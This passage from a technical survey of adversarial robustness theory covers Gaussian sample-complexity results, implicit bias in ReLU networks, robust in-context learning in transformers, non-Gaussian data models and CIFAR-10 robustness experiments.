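As the training set grows from 20 to 400 examples, the standard error of the adversarially trained classifier nearly triples, and the gap to ordinary training grows from under 2 points to about 6. With few examples, many of the weak coordinates have averages above 0.4 by chance, so the classifier keeps them and benefits from them on clean inputs. As the averages become more accurate, adversarial training discards more of the weak coordinates. With 400 examples, about two typically remain, which get the same weight as the strong coordinate and mostly add noise. The standard error falls again once these are also discarded.

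In this example, the robust error still falls throughout as data are added. With a budget of 0.1, which is smaller than every coordinate's mean, the trained classifier eventually keeps all the coordinates and the gap closes.

The robust error can also rise with more data. With a budget of 0.29, just below the weak means, training on more data keeps more of the weak coordinates, each of which retains only 0.01 of signal under attack. The robust error rises from about 38.1% with 100 examples to 39.4% with unlimited data, although the best linear classifier reaches 4.3%. This happens because the linear loss depends only on the average score and not on the spread of the scores, so the calibration argument, which needs weights that can be rescaled freely, does not apply. With enough data, the logistic loss would lead to the 4.3% classifier.

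### ReLU networks on clustered data

A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. For linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent tends toward the maximum-margin solution. For neural networks, the solution that training reaches can be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi, Bartlett and Srebro (2023) study two-layer ReLU networks on data where each class consists of several clusters and the cluster centres are nearly orthogonal. They prove that gradient training produces a network that classifies new inputs accurately but can be fooled by small ℓ2 perturbations, even though much more robust networks of the same kind exist.

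A simple network shows how this can happen. Suppose the data form k clusters, half labelled positive and half negative, whose centres are exactly perpendicular to one another and lie at distance R from the origin. The network has one hidden unit per cluster, with output max(vⱼ·x, 0), where vⱼ is the unit vector towards centre j. It adds the outputs for positive clusters and subtracts those for negative ones.

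At the centre of a positive cluster, one unit outputs R and the others output 0. An adversary can lower the active unit's output by a and raise each of the k/2 negative units by b. The prediction flips once a + bk/2 reaches R, and the cheapest way to get there is to set a = b. The perturbation then has length

R/√(1 + k/2).

With 200 clusters, this is a tenth of R. The centres are R√2 apart, so a rule that picks the nearest centre tolerates perturbations up to R/√2, or 71% of R. The network is fragile because it adds up many small contributions from the wrong clusters, much as an ℓ∞ adversary exploits many small weights.

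Squaring each unit's output removes this weakness. The squares of the adversary's k/2 increases must now add up to (R − a)², which is also the amount the increases add to the squared length of the perturbation. Spreading the change over many units therefore no longer shortens the perturbation. The shortest successful perturbation has length R/√2, the same as for the nearest-centre rule.

In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) replace the ReLU activation with a polynomial version and prove that gradient training on clustered data then produces an accurate and robust network without adversarial training. Whether implicit bias harms robustness therefore depends on how well the architecture suits the data.

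### A transformer that learns robust classifiers from examples

The methods above train one classifier for one distribution. Kumano (October 2026) asks whether a model adversarially trained once on many Gaussian tasks can classify robustly on a new task after seeing only a few clean examples.

In every task, the data have the form x = yUa, where a is drawn from N(μ, Σ) and U is a rotation or reflection chosen at random for the task. All tasks share μ and Σ, so they differ only in orientation. The model receives N labelled examples in its prompt, followed by a query to classify. An adversary perturbs the query within an ℓ2 limit, but not the examples. The parameters stay fixed after training, so the model adapts to a new task only through the prompt (in-context learning).

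The model is a linear transformer. A transformer processes a sequence of vectors in layers, and each attention layer updates every vector with a weighted combination of the others. The linear version leaves out the softmax function that normally determines these weights, so its output is a linear function of the query, with coefficients that depend on the prompt.

#### Why depth matters

For ℓ2 attacks, the best robust weights on a task with U = I are (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ grows with the attack budget. The transformer has to compute this direction from its prompt without inverting a matrix. A long prompt has enough examples to estimate μ and Σ. In the construction that Kumano uses, the first layer can produce only multiples of μ. The second layer adds a term in Σμ, the third adds a term in Σ²μ, and so on.

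Let r be the number of distinct variances in Σ, counting a variance only if μ has a nonzero component in its directions. The robust weights are always a combination of μ, Σμ, …, Σ^(r−1)μ, and in general no shorter list is enough. The theorems therefore require at least r layers.

In the earlier example with means 2 and 0.5, variances 1 and 0.01, and a budget of about 0.70, r is 2. The best robust weights, about (1.5, 1.46), equal 2.93μ − 2.18Σμ, which two layers can produce. A single layer produces weights along μ, which have a robust error of 8.0%, compared with 6.6% for the best weights.

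#### What training finds

Kumano proves that suitable parameters exist with a robust error that exceeds the robust Bayes error by an amount of order at most 1/N, whatever the orientation of the task. Adversarial training also finds such parameters. If the model minimises the adversarial loss over T training tasks, its excess robust error on any new task is, with high probability, at most a constant times

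1/√T + 1/N.

The first term reflects what the model must learn across tasks, and the second what it must learn about the new task from the prompt. Increasing only T or only N may leave an excess. The constant can depend on d, so the bound doesn't show how many tasks a high-dimensional problem requires.

Standard training leads to the weights Σ⁻¹μ, which are the most accurate on clean inputs. If r = 1, these point in the same direction as the robust weights, so standard training is enough. If r is at least 2 and the perturbation budget is positive, the robust error of standard training stays above the optimum even with unlimited tasks and examples. In the same cases, adversarial training reduces standard accuracy, because no weights minimize both errors.

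These theorems assume that training finds the lowest possible loss, which gradient descent may fail to do in a deep network. Kumano proves a result for gradient training only with two layers and r ≤ 2, and with everything held fixed except one matrix in the last layer, which makes the loss convex in that matrix. If the parameters stay within a fixed bound, the excess robust error after training for a time s is of order at most 1/s + 1/√T + 1/N.

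#### How many examples the prompt needs

Kumano proves that one example in the prompt can be enough for standard prediction while robust prediction needs on the order of √d examples. Both counts are for reaching the same fixed excess over the best possible error. The result holds when the mean has length of order √d, the noise has constant size in every direction, and the perturbation budget leaves only a constant length of the mean intact.

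The √d can be derived from a calculation with unit noise. Averaging the prompt's examples gives weights whose angle with μ has cosine about 1 − 1/(2N) when ‖μ‖₂ = √d. This error in direction shortens the signal by about √d/(2N). The reduction hardly matters on clean inputs, where the signal has length √d, but an attack leaves only a constant length. Preserving that remaining signal requires N of order √d.

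With d = 10,000, a mean of length 100 and a perturbation budget of 97, the robust Bayes error is 0.13%. A classifier trained on one example has a standard classification error of nearly 0 but a robust error of nearly 100%. The robust error falls to about 15% with 25 examples, 2.2% with 50 and 0.6% with 100.

This √d arises differently from the one in the theorems of Schmidt and colleagues, where the noise grows as d^(1/4) and the budget is a fixed fraction of the mean. Here the noise is constant, and the budget approaches the length of the mean as d grows. If the budget were half that length, a single example would also be enough for robust prediction when d is large.

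#### Experiments

Kumano tested the theory with an ℓ2 budget of 0.8 on synthetic tasks with 100 coordinates, ten of which carry signal at ten different variances, so r = 10. With 40,000 training tasks and 100,000 examples per prompt, a ten-layer model essentially reached the robust Bayes error after adversarial training but stayed far from it after standard training. A two-layer model came close to the optimum, which shows that the depth condition is sufficient but not always necessary.

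The next table is for ten-layer models trained on 1,000 tasks. It gives standard and robust accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Examples in the prompt | Standard training: standard / robust | Adversarial training: standard / robust |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% / 63.5% | 84.8% / 67.8% |
| 100 | 98.0% / 45.1% | 93.6% / 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% / 45.1% | 94.0% / 77.6% |

The best possible robust accuracy for this distribution is about 77.8%, so the adversarially trained model is within a fraction of a percentage point of the optimum. After standard training, longer prompts raise accuracy on clean inputs but reduce average robust accuracy, though robust accuracy varied widely between runs. In the limit, the most accurate weights would have a robust accuracy of only about 5%, because they rely mainly on the coordinates with the least noise.

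Kumano's image experiments used six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention. Each task was to tell two classes apart, given 50 examples of each, and the test classes did not appear in training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, it raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered standard accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%.

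In these experiments, the model received each image as 512 numbers from a principal component analysis, and the adversary perturbed those numbers rather than the pixels. The results support the claim that robustness can carry over to new classes, but they aren't comparable with the CIFAR-10 results for pixel attacks.

The theory also covers only new tasks that are Gaussian and have the same μ and Σ as the training tasks, apart from orientation. The model can therefore learn during training how strongly to discount low-noise directions. Kumano leaves non-Gaussian inputs and tasks with different means or covariances to future work, and says the approach's practical value at the scale of modern foundation models is unknown. Kumano also reports using generative AI tools to help formulate and prove the theorems, and checking every proof independently.

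## Do the results survive when the data are not Gaussian?

Some results survive, but the gap between standard and robust learning depends heavily on the data distribution. In the Gaussian model, inputs can fall anywhere in space, the two classes overlap, and both have the same covariance. If inputs are confined to part of the space, a robust classifier may need no more examples than a standard one. If the classes don't overlap, it may need d times as many or only a constant factor more. If their covariances differ, the most accurate classifier can be fragile even when a robust one exists.

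### Coordinates with only two values

Schmidt and colleagues compare the Gaussian model with a Bernoulli model, in which every coordinate of an input is +1 or −1. Class +1 has a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, and class −1 has the opposite pattern. Each coordinate of an input independently matches its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ.

Each coordinate of the class mean is then 2τ or −2τ, and when τ is small, the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation close to 1. A coordinate therefore carries about as much information about the class as one with mean ±1 and σ = 1/(2τ) in the Gaussian model. Standard learning is equally easy in the two models. If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), a linear classifier trained on one example has standard error at most 1% with high probability.

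Linear classifiers have the same difficulty with ℓ∞ attacks. A linear classifier with weights w has an average score of at most 2τ‖w‖₁, and the adversary can subtract ε‖w‖₁, so a budget above 2τ makes the average score negative for any weights. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no linear classifier has a small robust error once ε exceeds 3τ. For smaller budgets, they prove that every linear learner has an expected robust error close to 1/2 until n reaches order ε²d, apart from a logarithmic factor. When τ is of order d^(−1/4) and ε is a fixed fraction of τ, this bound is again about √d examples.

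Rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes every ℓ∞ perturbation with ε below 1. A classifier that rounds its inputs first therefore has the same robust error as standard error, so one example is enough to learn a robust classifier.

The next table compares the two models for d = 10,000. The Gaussian column repeats the earlier example with σ = 5 and ε = 0.5. The binary columns use τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, so in both models ε is half the size of each coordinate's mean. All the classifiers average their training examples.

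| Examples | Gaussian | Binary, linear | Binary, with thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 0.002% |
| 4 | 71% | about 54% | practically 0 |
| 8 | 3.4% | about 1.6% | practically 0 |

With thresholding, the last column would be the same for ε = 0.9.

The Gaussian lower bound fails for binary data because an attack with ε below 1 cannot make inputs from the two classes look alike. The adversary can still shift the class averages to the same point, but the classifier can still tell the original values apart. For example, lowering a coordinate by 0.1 turns 1 into 0.9 and −1 into −1.1. In terms of the pairing argument, two different binary inputs differ by 2 in some coordinate, so the adversary cannot make them identical when ε is below 1, and the robust Bayes error equals the ordinary Bayes error. At ε = 1 the robust error jumps to 1/2, because the adversary can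 set every coordinate to 0.

### Thresholding real images

MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so Schmidt and colleagues tested whether thresholding helps there too. They replaced a network's first layer with two fixed functions of each pixel value x between 0 and 1, max(x − ε, 0) and max(x − (1 − ε), 0). For a black pixel, both stay at 0 if the adversary can change the pixel by at most ε, so attacks on the background have no effect.

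With this thresholding layer, networks reached a given robust accuracy with far fewer training images. With ordinary training, a network that had the layer was nearly as robust at ε = 0.1 as the best networks of the time. The original network could have learned the thresholding functions, so the benefit came from building them in rather than from a more powerful architecture. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference.

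The binary model also suggests a limit for MNIST. With pixels between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the adversary turn every image uniformly grey. Shaeiri and colleagues came fairly close to this limit. Adversarial training from random weights failed at budgets above about 0.35, but by starting from a network already trained at 0.3, they reached 90% robust accuracy at 0.4. Training also appeared to work at budgets of 0.5 and above, but no classifier can do better than guessing there, so the attack used in training must have failed to find the worst perturbations.

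### Inputs that never occur

Gaussian noise gives every region of space some probability, so the Bayes classifier's decision in each region affects its standard error. When the data leave part of the space empty, standard error does not depend on how a classifier behaves there. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out that a classifier can then be perfectly accurate and still be fragile, because an attack can push an input into the empty part.

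Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, propose giving each point that the data distribution cannot produce the Bayes label of the nearest point that it can. They argue that this makes the regions in which predictions stay constant as large as possible without losing accuracy. Thresholding each coordinate of binary data is an example of this rule, because it finds the nearest possible input.

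### Classes with space between them

Bhattacharjee and colleagues study classes that a linear classifier can separate perfectly even under attack, and show that robust learning can need order d times as many examples as standard learning for these classes. This gap has a different source from the one that Dan and colleagues found between the excess errors of robust and standard learning. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the ratio between the two excess errors in the Gaussian results comes from the ratio between the lowest possible robust and standard errors. The excess errors can therefore differ by a factor of d only if the lowest possible errors differ by about a factor of d, but both of those are 0 when the classes are separated.

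When the attack leaves some space between the classes, Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid the dependence on d with an adversarial version of the perceptron, which changes its weights only when it makes a mistake. For each training example, the adversarial version finds the perturbed input z with the lowest score yw·z. If that score is not positive, it adds yz to the weights.

By the usual perceptron argument, the number of these updates is at most of order (width/margin)², where the width is the Euclidean diameter of the attacked data and the margin is the one left after the attack. This is because each update moves the weights towards a separating direction by at least the margin, while the length of the weights grows more slowly. A classifier chosen at random from the n steps therefore has an expected robust error of at most order (width/margin)²/n.

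For example, suppose the data have width 10 and lie at least 1 from the best boundary. Ignoring constants, the bound on the standard error is 100/n. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 increases the width to 11 and halves the margin, so the bound rises to 484/n. With a budget of 0.9 it is about 13,900/n, and with a budget of 1 it is infinite. The bound grows well before the margin reaches zero, but it does not depend on the number of dimensions.

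Under an ℓ∞ budget, this bound can depend on d again, because the attack can add up to 2ε√d to the Euclidean width. The bound is independent of d only if the enlarged width stays within a constant multiple of the remaining margin.

### Worst cases over many distributions

In theories that make no assumption about the data distribution, there is no gap between standard and robust learning. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, in the worst case over distributions, robust learning needs the same number of examples as standard learning, up to a constant factor. This holds for any rule about which perturbations the adversary may use.

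This result is consistent with the Gaussian theorem. On the hardest distributions, even ordinary learning of linear classifiers needs a number of examples proportional to d. In the setting of Schmidt and colleagues, ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs about √d, both fewer than in that worst case.

Smoothness assumptions give a similar picture. Zhang and colleagues assume that the probability of each class changes smoothly with the input, that inputs fill a cube with roughly even density, and that few inputs have class probabilities close to 1/2. In a simple case, where the class probabilities change at a bounded rate and the share of inputs with probabilities within t of 1/2 is at most proportional to t, the best worst-case excess over the ordinary Bayes error, under an ℓ2 budget ε, is of order

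n^(−2/(2+d)) + ε.

The first term is the same without an adversary, and the second is the error that the attack adds even for the best classifier. So in this family, the attack does not change the rate at which the learning error falls. Learning is very slow with or without the attack. With 10 coordinates, halving the first term takes 64 times as many examples, whereas in the Gaussian model doubling the data eventually halves the excess error.

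Some guarantees hold for distributions closer to the Gaussian. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2025 algorithm by Lange and Vasilyan for isotropic log-concave inputs, a family that includes Gaussians and uniform distributions on convex shapes. The algorithm nearly matches the accuracy of the best linear classifier, and the share of inputs whose prediction an attack can change is at most of order ε plus the target accuracy.

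### Data concentrated in a small volume

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) ask which distributions allow a robust classifier. They assume that inputs in d dimensions have length at most 1 and that the adversary has an ℓ2 budget of ε. They prove that if a classifier has small robust error, at least one class must have almost all its probability in a set whose volume is at most of order e^(−dε).

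The reason is geometric. The classifier is robustly right about an input only if it correctly labels the whole ball of radius ε around it, so the input must lie at least ε inside the region the classifier gives that label. In high dimensions, removing an outer layer of thickness ε from a region leaves almost none of its volume. With 784 coordinates, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, shrinking a ball's radius from 1 to 0.9 leaves about 10⁻³⁶ of its volume.

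This condition is weaker than it sounds, because small volume does not imply low dimension. For example, an isotropic Gaussian cloud with a typical radius of 0.8 lies almost entirely inside that trimmed ball, although it varies in all 784 directions. The condition can also imply very little, as when one class makes up 95% of the data, so that a constant classifier is already quite robust.

Small volume is also not enough for robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. If an input from each class falls outside that class's set with probability at most δ, and within 2ε of another class's set with probability at most γ, then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. This classifier assigns each class the region within ε of its set and resolves any overlaps.

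The theorem relies on the separation between the sets, and the sets themselves can be large. For two isotropic Gaussian classes, we can choose the two half-spaces more than ε from the middle boundary, one on each side. Both δ and γ then equal Φ(−(‖μ‖₂ − ε)/σ), so the theorem gives exactly twice the robust Bayes error.

The theorem also covers cases that the shared-covariance model cannot describe. In one of Pal and colleagues' examples, inputs lie in a cube with coordinates from −1 to 1. Class 1 is spread evenly over a thin slab around x₁ = 0, and class 2 over a thin slab around x₂ = 0. The slabs cross, and both classes have mean zero, so the difference between their means does not help distinguish them. As the slabs become thinner, the guaranteed robust error approaches 2ε in any dimension. The rule that chooses the nearer slab has an error of about 1.4ε, or 7% for ε = 0.05.

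Some earlier impossibility theorems also do not rule out robust classifiers for such examples. One shows that if a class is spread widely enough over a high-dimensional sphere, any classifier has adversarial examples for almost all inputs from that class. The theorem relies on this spread, as the isoperimetric inequality for Gaussians does. Pal and colleagues place one class within an angle of 0.1 of a single point, with the density rising steeply towards that point, and spread the other class over the rest of the sphere. The theorem then gives no useful bound, and a flat boundary between the classes is robust.

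Pal and colleagues also build a classifier for data near low-dimensional subspaces, one for each class. It writes a new input as a combination of a few training examples, then predicts from those examples' labels. They prove that the prediction stays the same throughout a polyhedron around the input, and this polyhedron can extend much further in some directions than in others. But the guarantee requires training examples that lie exactly on the subspaces, and they acknowledge that real datasets may not have this structure.

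### Few underlying factors

Low-dimensional structure can also reduce the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Javanmard and Mehrabi (2024) in which such structure allows a classifier to be nearly optimal for both.

For example, suppose k hidden Gaussian factors determine all d coordinates, and a change of size a in the factors moves the input by a√d. A classifier that first recovers the factors can ignore any part of a perturbation that no change in the factors could produce. An ℓ2 perturbation of size at most ε then changes the recovered factors by at most ε/√d. With d = 10,000 and ε = 1, this change is at most 0.01, so the most accurate rule is also nearly the most robust.

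In this case, though, the distance between the class means also grows in proportion to √d. A constant ℓ2 budget matters little in the full-dimensional model of Schmidt and colleagues for the same reason. An ℓ∞ budget of ε allows perturbations of ℓ2 length ε√d, which can move the factors by as much as ε, so low dimension alone does not guarantee protection.

A classifier may also fail to use the data's low-dimensional structure. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates that natural images have a dimension of about 10 to 24, while the sets of inputs that the most robust CIFAR-10 networks associate with a class have a dimension of about 150 to 250.

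### Classes with different covariances

The two-class results so far assume that both Gaussians have the same covariance. *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (Richardson and Weiss, 2020) shows that without this assumption, the Bayes classifier can be vulnerable to adversarial examples even when it is almost perfectly accurate.

Suppose one class has almost no noise in some direction, while the other class has noise in every direction. Richardson and Weiss prove that as the first class's noise in that direction shrinks to zero, almost all its inputs come arbitrarily close to the Bayes classifier's boundary. This can happen even in two dimensions.

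Suppose two classes are equally frequent, with class +1 distributed as N(0, 0.01²) and class −1 as N(0, 1). The Bayes classifier predicts +1 between −0.03 and 0.03, where the narrow density is higher, and has a standard error of 1.3%. An adversary with a budget of 0.04 can push every class +1 input out of this interval, so the classifier's robust error is 53%.

A robust classifier does exist in this example. Widening the interval to ±0.07 lowers the robust error to 4.5% and raises the standard error only to 2.8%, because few class −1 inputs fall so close to zero. So even when the Bayes classifier is fragile, there can be a robust classifier with only slightly higher standard error.

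*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) also studies classes with different covariances and shows that a robust classifier exists if the classes are strongly localised on suitable ellipsoids. The classifier it proposes chooses the nearest ellipsoid, with adjustments for the ellipsoids' shapes and the class frequencies. This is the same as quadratic discriminant analysis, the Bayes rule for Gaussian classes. That rule is the fragile one with the interval ±0.03 in the example on a line, so the existence of a robust classifier does not guarantee that this rule is robust.

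The Bayes classifier is robust when the noise is more alike. Richardson and Weiss consider classes made of several Gaussians, each stretched along its own low-dimensional subspace. If the variances along the subspaces match and the remaining noise is equally tiny everywhere, the Bayes classifier chooses the nearest subspace. Under further conditions that keep the Gaussians within a class well separated, almost all inputs then withstand any ℓ2 perturbation shorter than half the smallest distance between subspaces of different classes. The covariance matrices can still differ because the subspaces can point in different directions.

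The fragile case also occurs without Gaussian tails. Richardson and Weiss prove a version for features with finitely many levels. If one feature almost always takes the same value in class 1, and every combination of feature values has some probability in class 2, changing that feature by one level is enough to move almost any class 1 input across the boundary.

### Testing networks where the best classifier is known

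Richardson and Weiss used these results to build image datasets with a known Bayes classifier. They fitted mixtures of Gaussians to photographs of faces and to handwritten digits, then sampled new images from the mixtures. This gave 15 two-class tasks, such as telling smiling faces from others. In the symmetric version, all the Gaussians had the same small noise outside their subspaces, while in the asymmetric version each class also included a Gaussian with much larger noise.

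They measured the average length of the perturbation needed to change a correct prediction. On the face images, perturbations shorter than about 1.5 were almost invisible, while those of about 3 clearly changed the face. On the task of telling male from female faces, the Bayes classifier's average was 0.9 in the asymmetric version and 3.3 in the symmetric one.

They then trained other classifiers on the symmetric datasets, where the Bayes classifier is both accurate and robust. The results for smiling faces were as follows.

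| Classifier | Average perturbation needed |
|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 3.14 |
| Support vector machine with an RBF kernel | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.58 |

A support vector machine is trained to find the boundary with the largest margin, and the RBF kernel lets that boundary curve by comparing inputs according to their distance. The convolutional networks were accurate but fragile on all 15 tasks. Neither training them on up to a million images nor making them wider or deeper made them significantly more robust. So a shortage of data, which causes the fragility in the √d theorem, does not seem to explain these failures.

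Adversarial training with TRADES made the networks robust at only one of the settings tried, and at that setting they were much less accurate than the Bayes classifier or the RBF machine. The RBF machine's result shows that a fairly robust classifier can be learned from the same data. However, an attack gives only an upper limit on the shortest successful perturbation, so a stronger attack might narrow the measured difference in robustness between the trained classifiers.

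## What do the results say about real images?

The Gaussian model correctly predicts that robust image classifiers need more training data than ordinary ones. But photographs are not Gaussian, so the model's formula for the lowest robust error does not give a limit for image classifiers. A model with false assumptions can still predict a trend, so evidence for this trend does not show that images fit the model or that its numerical results apply to them.

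### Are photographs Gaussian?

When Gaussian classes share a covariance, the best boundary between any two of them is flat, so no classifier can beat the best linear one. CIFAR-10 doesn't fit this model. Linear classifiers trained on its raw pixels get roughly 40% of test images right, while the ordinary network that Carmon and colleagues used to label their extra images got 96%. A shortage of data can't explain a gap this large, because CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and each is only 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours).

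Giving each class its own covariance would allow curved boundaries, but the model still wouldn't fit real images. A Gaussian is symmetric about its mean μ, so μ + v and μ − v are equally probable for any vector v. The average of many photographs of cars is a dull blur, and reflecting one photograph through that average produces something like a photographic negative. A Gaussian model of car photographs would therefore generate negatives as often as normal pictures, whatever its covariance.

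The noise in real images is not isotropic either. If it were, every photograph in a class would look like the same blurred average covered in television static. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to have similar values, so the noise is far larger in some directions than in others. For example, if two neighbouring pixels have the same variance and a correlation of 0.95, their sum has 39 times the variance of their difference. In the Gaussian model, such unequal noise can create a conflict between accuracy and ℓ2 robustness.

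The images in a class also do not form a single cluster around their average. The class "bird" includes close-ups of heads and small dark shapes against the sky, and few pictures lie between the two. Richardson and Weiss used mixtures of several Gaussians for this reason when they modelled faces and digits. With enough components, a mixture can approximate almost any distribution, but the formulas for one Gaussian per class do not apply to it.

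### Are the features inside a network Gaussian?

A network usually classifies an image by applying a linear rule to the outputs of its last hidden layer, called features. Since a linear rule works well on features, they may be closer to the Gaussian model than pixels are.

*Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data Behave as Gaussian Mixtures* (Seddik, Louart and colleagues, 2020) studies the features of images made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a vector of Gaussian random numbers into a picture. A Gaussian vector is concentrated, meaning that any quantity that changes at a bounded rate with the vector is very likely to stay near its average, however many coordinates the vector has. Each layer of the GAN is Lipschitz, meaning that it can enlarge a change in its input by at most a fixed factor, and Lipschitz maps preserve concentration.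 The images are therefore concentrated, and so are the features that a second network computes from them, as long as the combined factor for all the layers doesn't grow with the dimension.

Seddik and colleagues then analyse the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between the features of every pair of images. Many standard methods, including support vector machines and spectral clustering, use the data only through this table. The paper proves that, as the numbers of images and features grow in proportion, the eigenvalues and leading eigenvectors of the Gram matrix depend only on each class's mean and covariance, so they are the same as for a Gaussian mixture with those means and covariances.

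Seddik and colleagues used three popular networks to compute features of 1,500 generated images of mushrooms, pizzas and hamburgers. The eigenvalues and the two leading eigenvectors closely matched those of the corresponding Gaussian mixture. They also matched for real photographs of the same three classes, although the theorem doesn't cover real photographs.

This result concerns averages over many features, and two distributions can have matching Gram matrices but very different robustness. Suppose an input has 10,000 coordinates, each drawn separately from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean 0.25 for class +1 or −0.25 for class −1, then multiplied by 10 and clipped to [−1, 1]. The theorem covers this distribution because multiplying by 10 and clipping is a Lipschitz map.

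In the Gaussian model with the same means and covariance as the original distribution, each coordinate has a mean of about 0.2 or −0.2. An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.5 can merge the two classes, so no classifier does better than guessing. In the original distribution, about 92% of the coordinates are exactly −1 or +1, and the adversary can change the sign of only about 4%. A classifier that rounds every coordinate to −1 or +1 and follows the majority makes almost no errors under the same attack.

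Training can also make features more Gaussian. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* starts from FARE-4, an image encoder with some resistance to attacks, and adds layers that reduce its output to 128 features. Their training objective rewards features that separate the classes and have similar variance in every direction. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it also penalises departures from a Gaussian shape.

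After this training, the features of every class in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet passed Mardia's test, which compares a sample's asymmetry and tail weight with those of a Gaussian. This is evidence only about features trained to be Gaussian, not the features that networks ordinarily learn. Passing also means only that the test detected no difference from a Gaussian in either property.

### What a guarantee about features implies for pixels

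The same 2026 paper uses its features to certify individual predictions, which means calculating a distance within which no ℓ2 perturbation changes the classifier's output. The classifier is the quadratic rule that would be optimal if the classes were Gaussian. The certificate in feature space follows from the rule's formula, so it holds even if the features aren't Gaussian. If they are far from Gaussian, the rule may make more mistakes or certify smaller distances.

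Converting the certificate to pixels requires knowing how much the encoder can enlarge a perturbation. If a pixel change of length t moves the features by at most Lt, a prediction that withstands feature changes of length R also withstands pixel changes of length R/L. With R = 2 and L = 4, the certified pixel distance is 0.5. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* estimates L near each image statistically instead of proving an upper limit, so its pixel certificates are not complete proofs. If the estimate were 4 but the true value were 8, the prediction would be guaranteed to hold only up to 0.25.

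With these estimates, the classifier had a standard accuracy of 90.1% on CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly with a certificate covering the budget, was 84.5% for an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, 78.2% for 0.5 and 40.5% for 1. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1.74, so these figures provide little information about robustness to ℓ∞ attacks.

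The paper also bounds how much certified accuracy can drop when features are only approximately Gaussian. Accuracy on the true features is lower than on the fitted Gaussian mixture by at most √(K/2), where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. For K = 0.02, the possible loss is 10 percentage points. But the divergence adds up over independent features. If each of the 128 features contributed 0.01, K would be 1.28 and the possible loss would be 80 points. Mardia's test doesn't measure K, so passing it doesn't show that K is small enough for the bound to be useful.

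A lower bound on robust error in feature space does not transfer to pixels without further assumptions. Even if an adversary who alters features directly could merge two classes, an adversary who alters pixels may be unable to produce the required change in the features, because small pixel changes may barely move the encoder's output in that direction. The lower bound also applies only to classifiers that use those features, and another classifier could use other information in the image.

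### Does robustness on images take more data?

The trend that the Gaussian model predicts is easier to test than the model's assumptions. Schmidt and colleagues first tested for overfitting. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified almost all of its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Its accuracy on unperturbed test images was about 87%. (The paper calls this figure an error, but the context shows that it is an accuracy.) On MNIST, accuracy under attack was about 90% on test images and similar on training images.

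The Gaussian model reproduces the pattern seen on CIFAR-10. In the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates, σ = 5, ε = 0.5 and four training examples, the average of the training examples contains a quarter of each one's noise, so each gets a score of about 72,500, compared with 10,000 for a new input. The adversary can subtract about 10,800 from either score. The classifier is therefore right about every training example under attack but only 29% of new inputs, even though it makes practically no errors on new inputs without an attack.

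This agreement is weak evidence for the Gaussian model in particular, because any learner that fits the noise in its training data can show the same pattern. Schmidt and colleagues next tested the effect of the number of examples directly, by training networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They made each larger subset by adding images to the previous one. For each subset size and test budget, they kept the best result over several training budgets and network sizes.

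On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same standard accuracy. The difference is clearest on SVHN because it has more than 600,000 training images. Standard accuracy levelled off there well before robust accuracy did. For almost all test budgets, training with the largest budget tried gave the best robust accuracy. This is consistent with the linear theory, where the best training budget is usually larger than the test budget.

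These experiments confirm the direction of the prediction but not the factor of √d, because Schmidt and colleagues varied the number of images, not the number of pixels. They also measured how many images one training method needs, whereas the theorem concerns the best possible learner. The results therefore don't show that robust training on CIFAR-10, where √d is about 55, needs 55 times the 50,000 training images, or about 2.8 million.

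The number of pixels in an image is not the right measure of its dimension. Suppose we enlarge every image by replacing each pixel with four identical copies. This quadruples d and doubles √d, but learning gets no harder. A classifier can average the four copies to recover the original pixel, and an ℓ∞ attack with budget ε changes that average by at most ε. The theorem assumes that the noise in each coordinate is independent, but the noise in neighbouring pixels of a photograph is not.

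### What higher robust accuracy means for the original conjecture

Schmidt and colleagues conjectured that methods of the time might be unable to do much better on CIFAR-10 because the dataset was too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. Their 47% matched the best published result in 2018. By 2021, the best result was about 66%, according to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021). Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% in 2023. The three tests did not all use the same attack, so the differences between their results are approximate.

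The 2023 result used only CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and images generated from them. The dataset therefore contains enough information for a robust accuracy of at least 70.69%, so the conjecture is wrong if it is read to mean that the dataset limits robust accuracy to about 50%.

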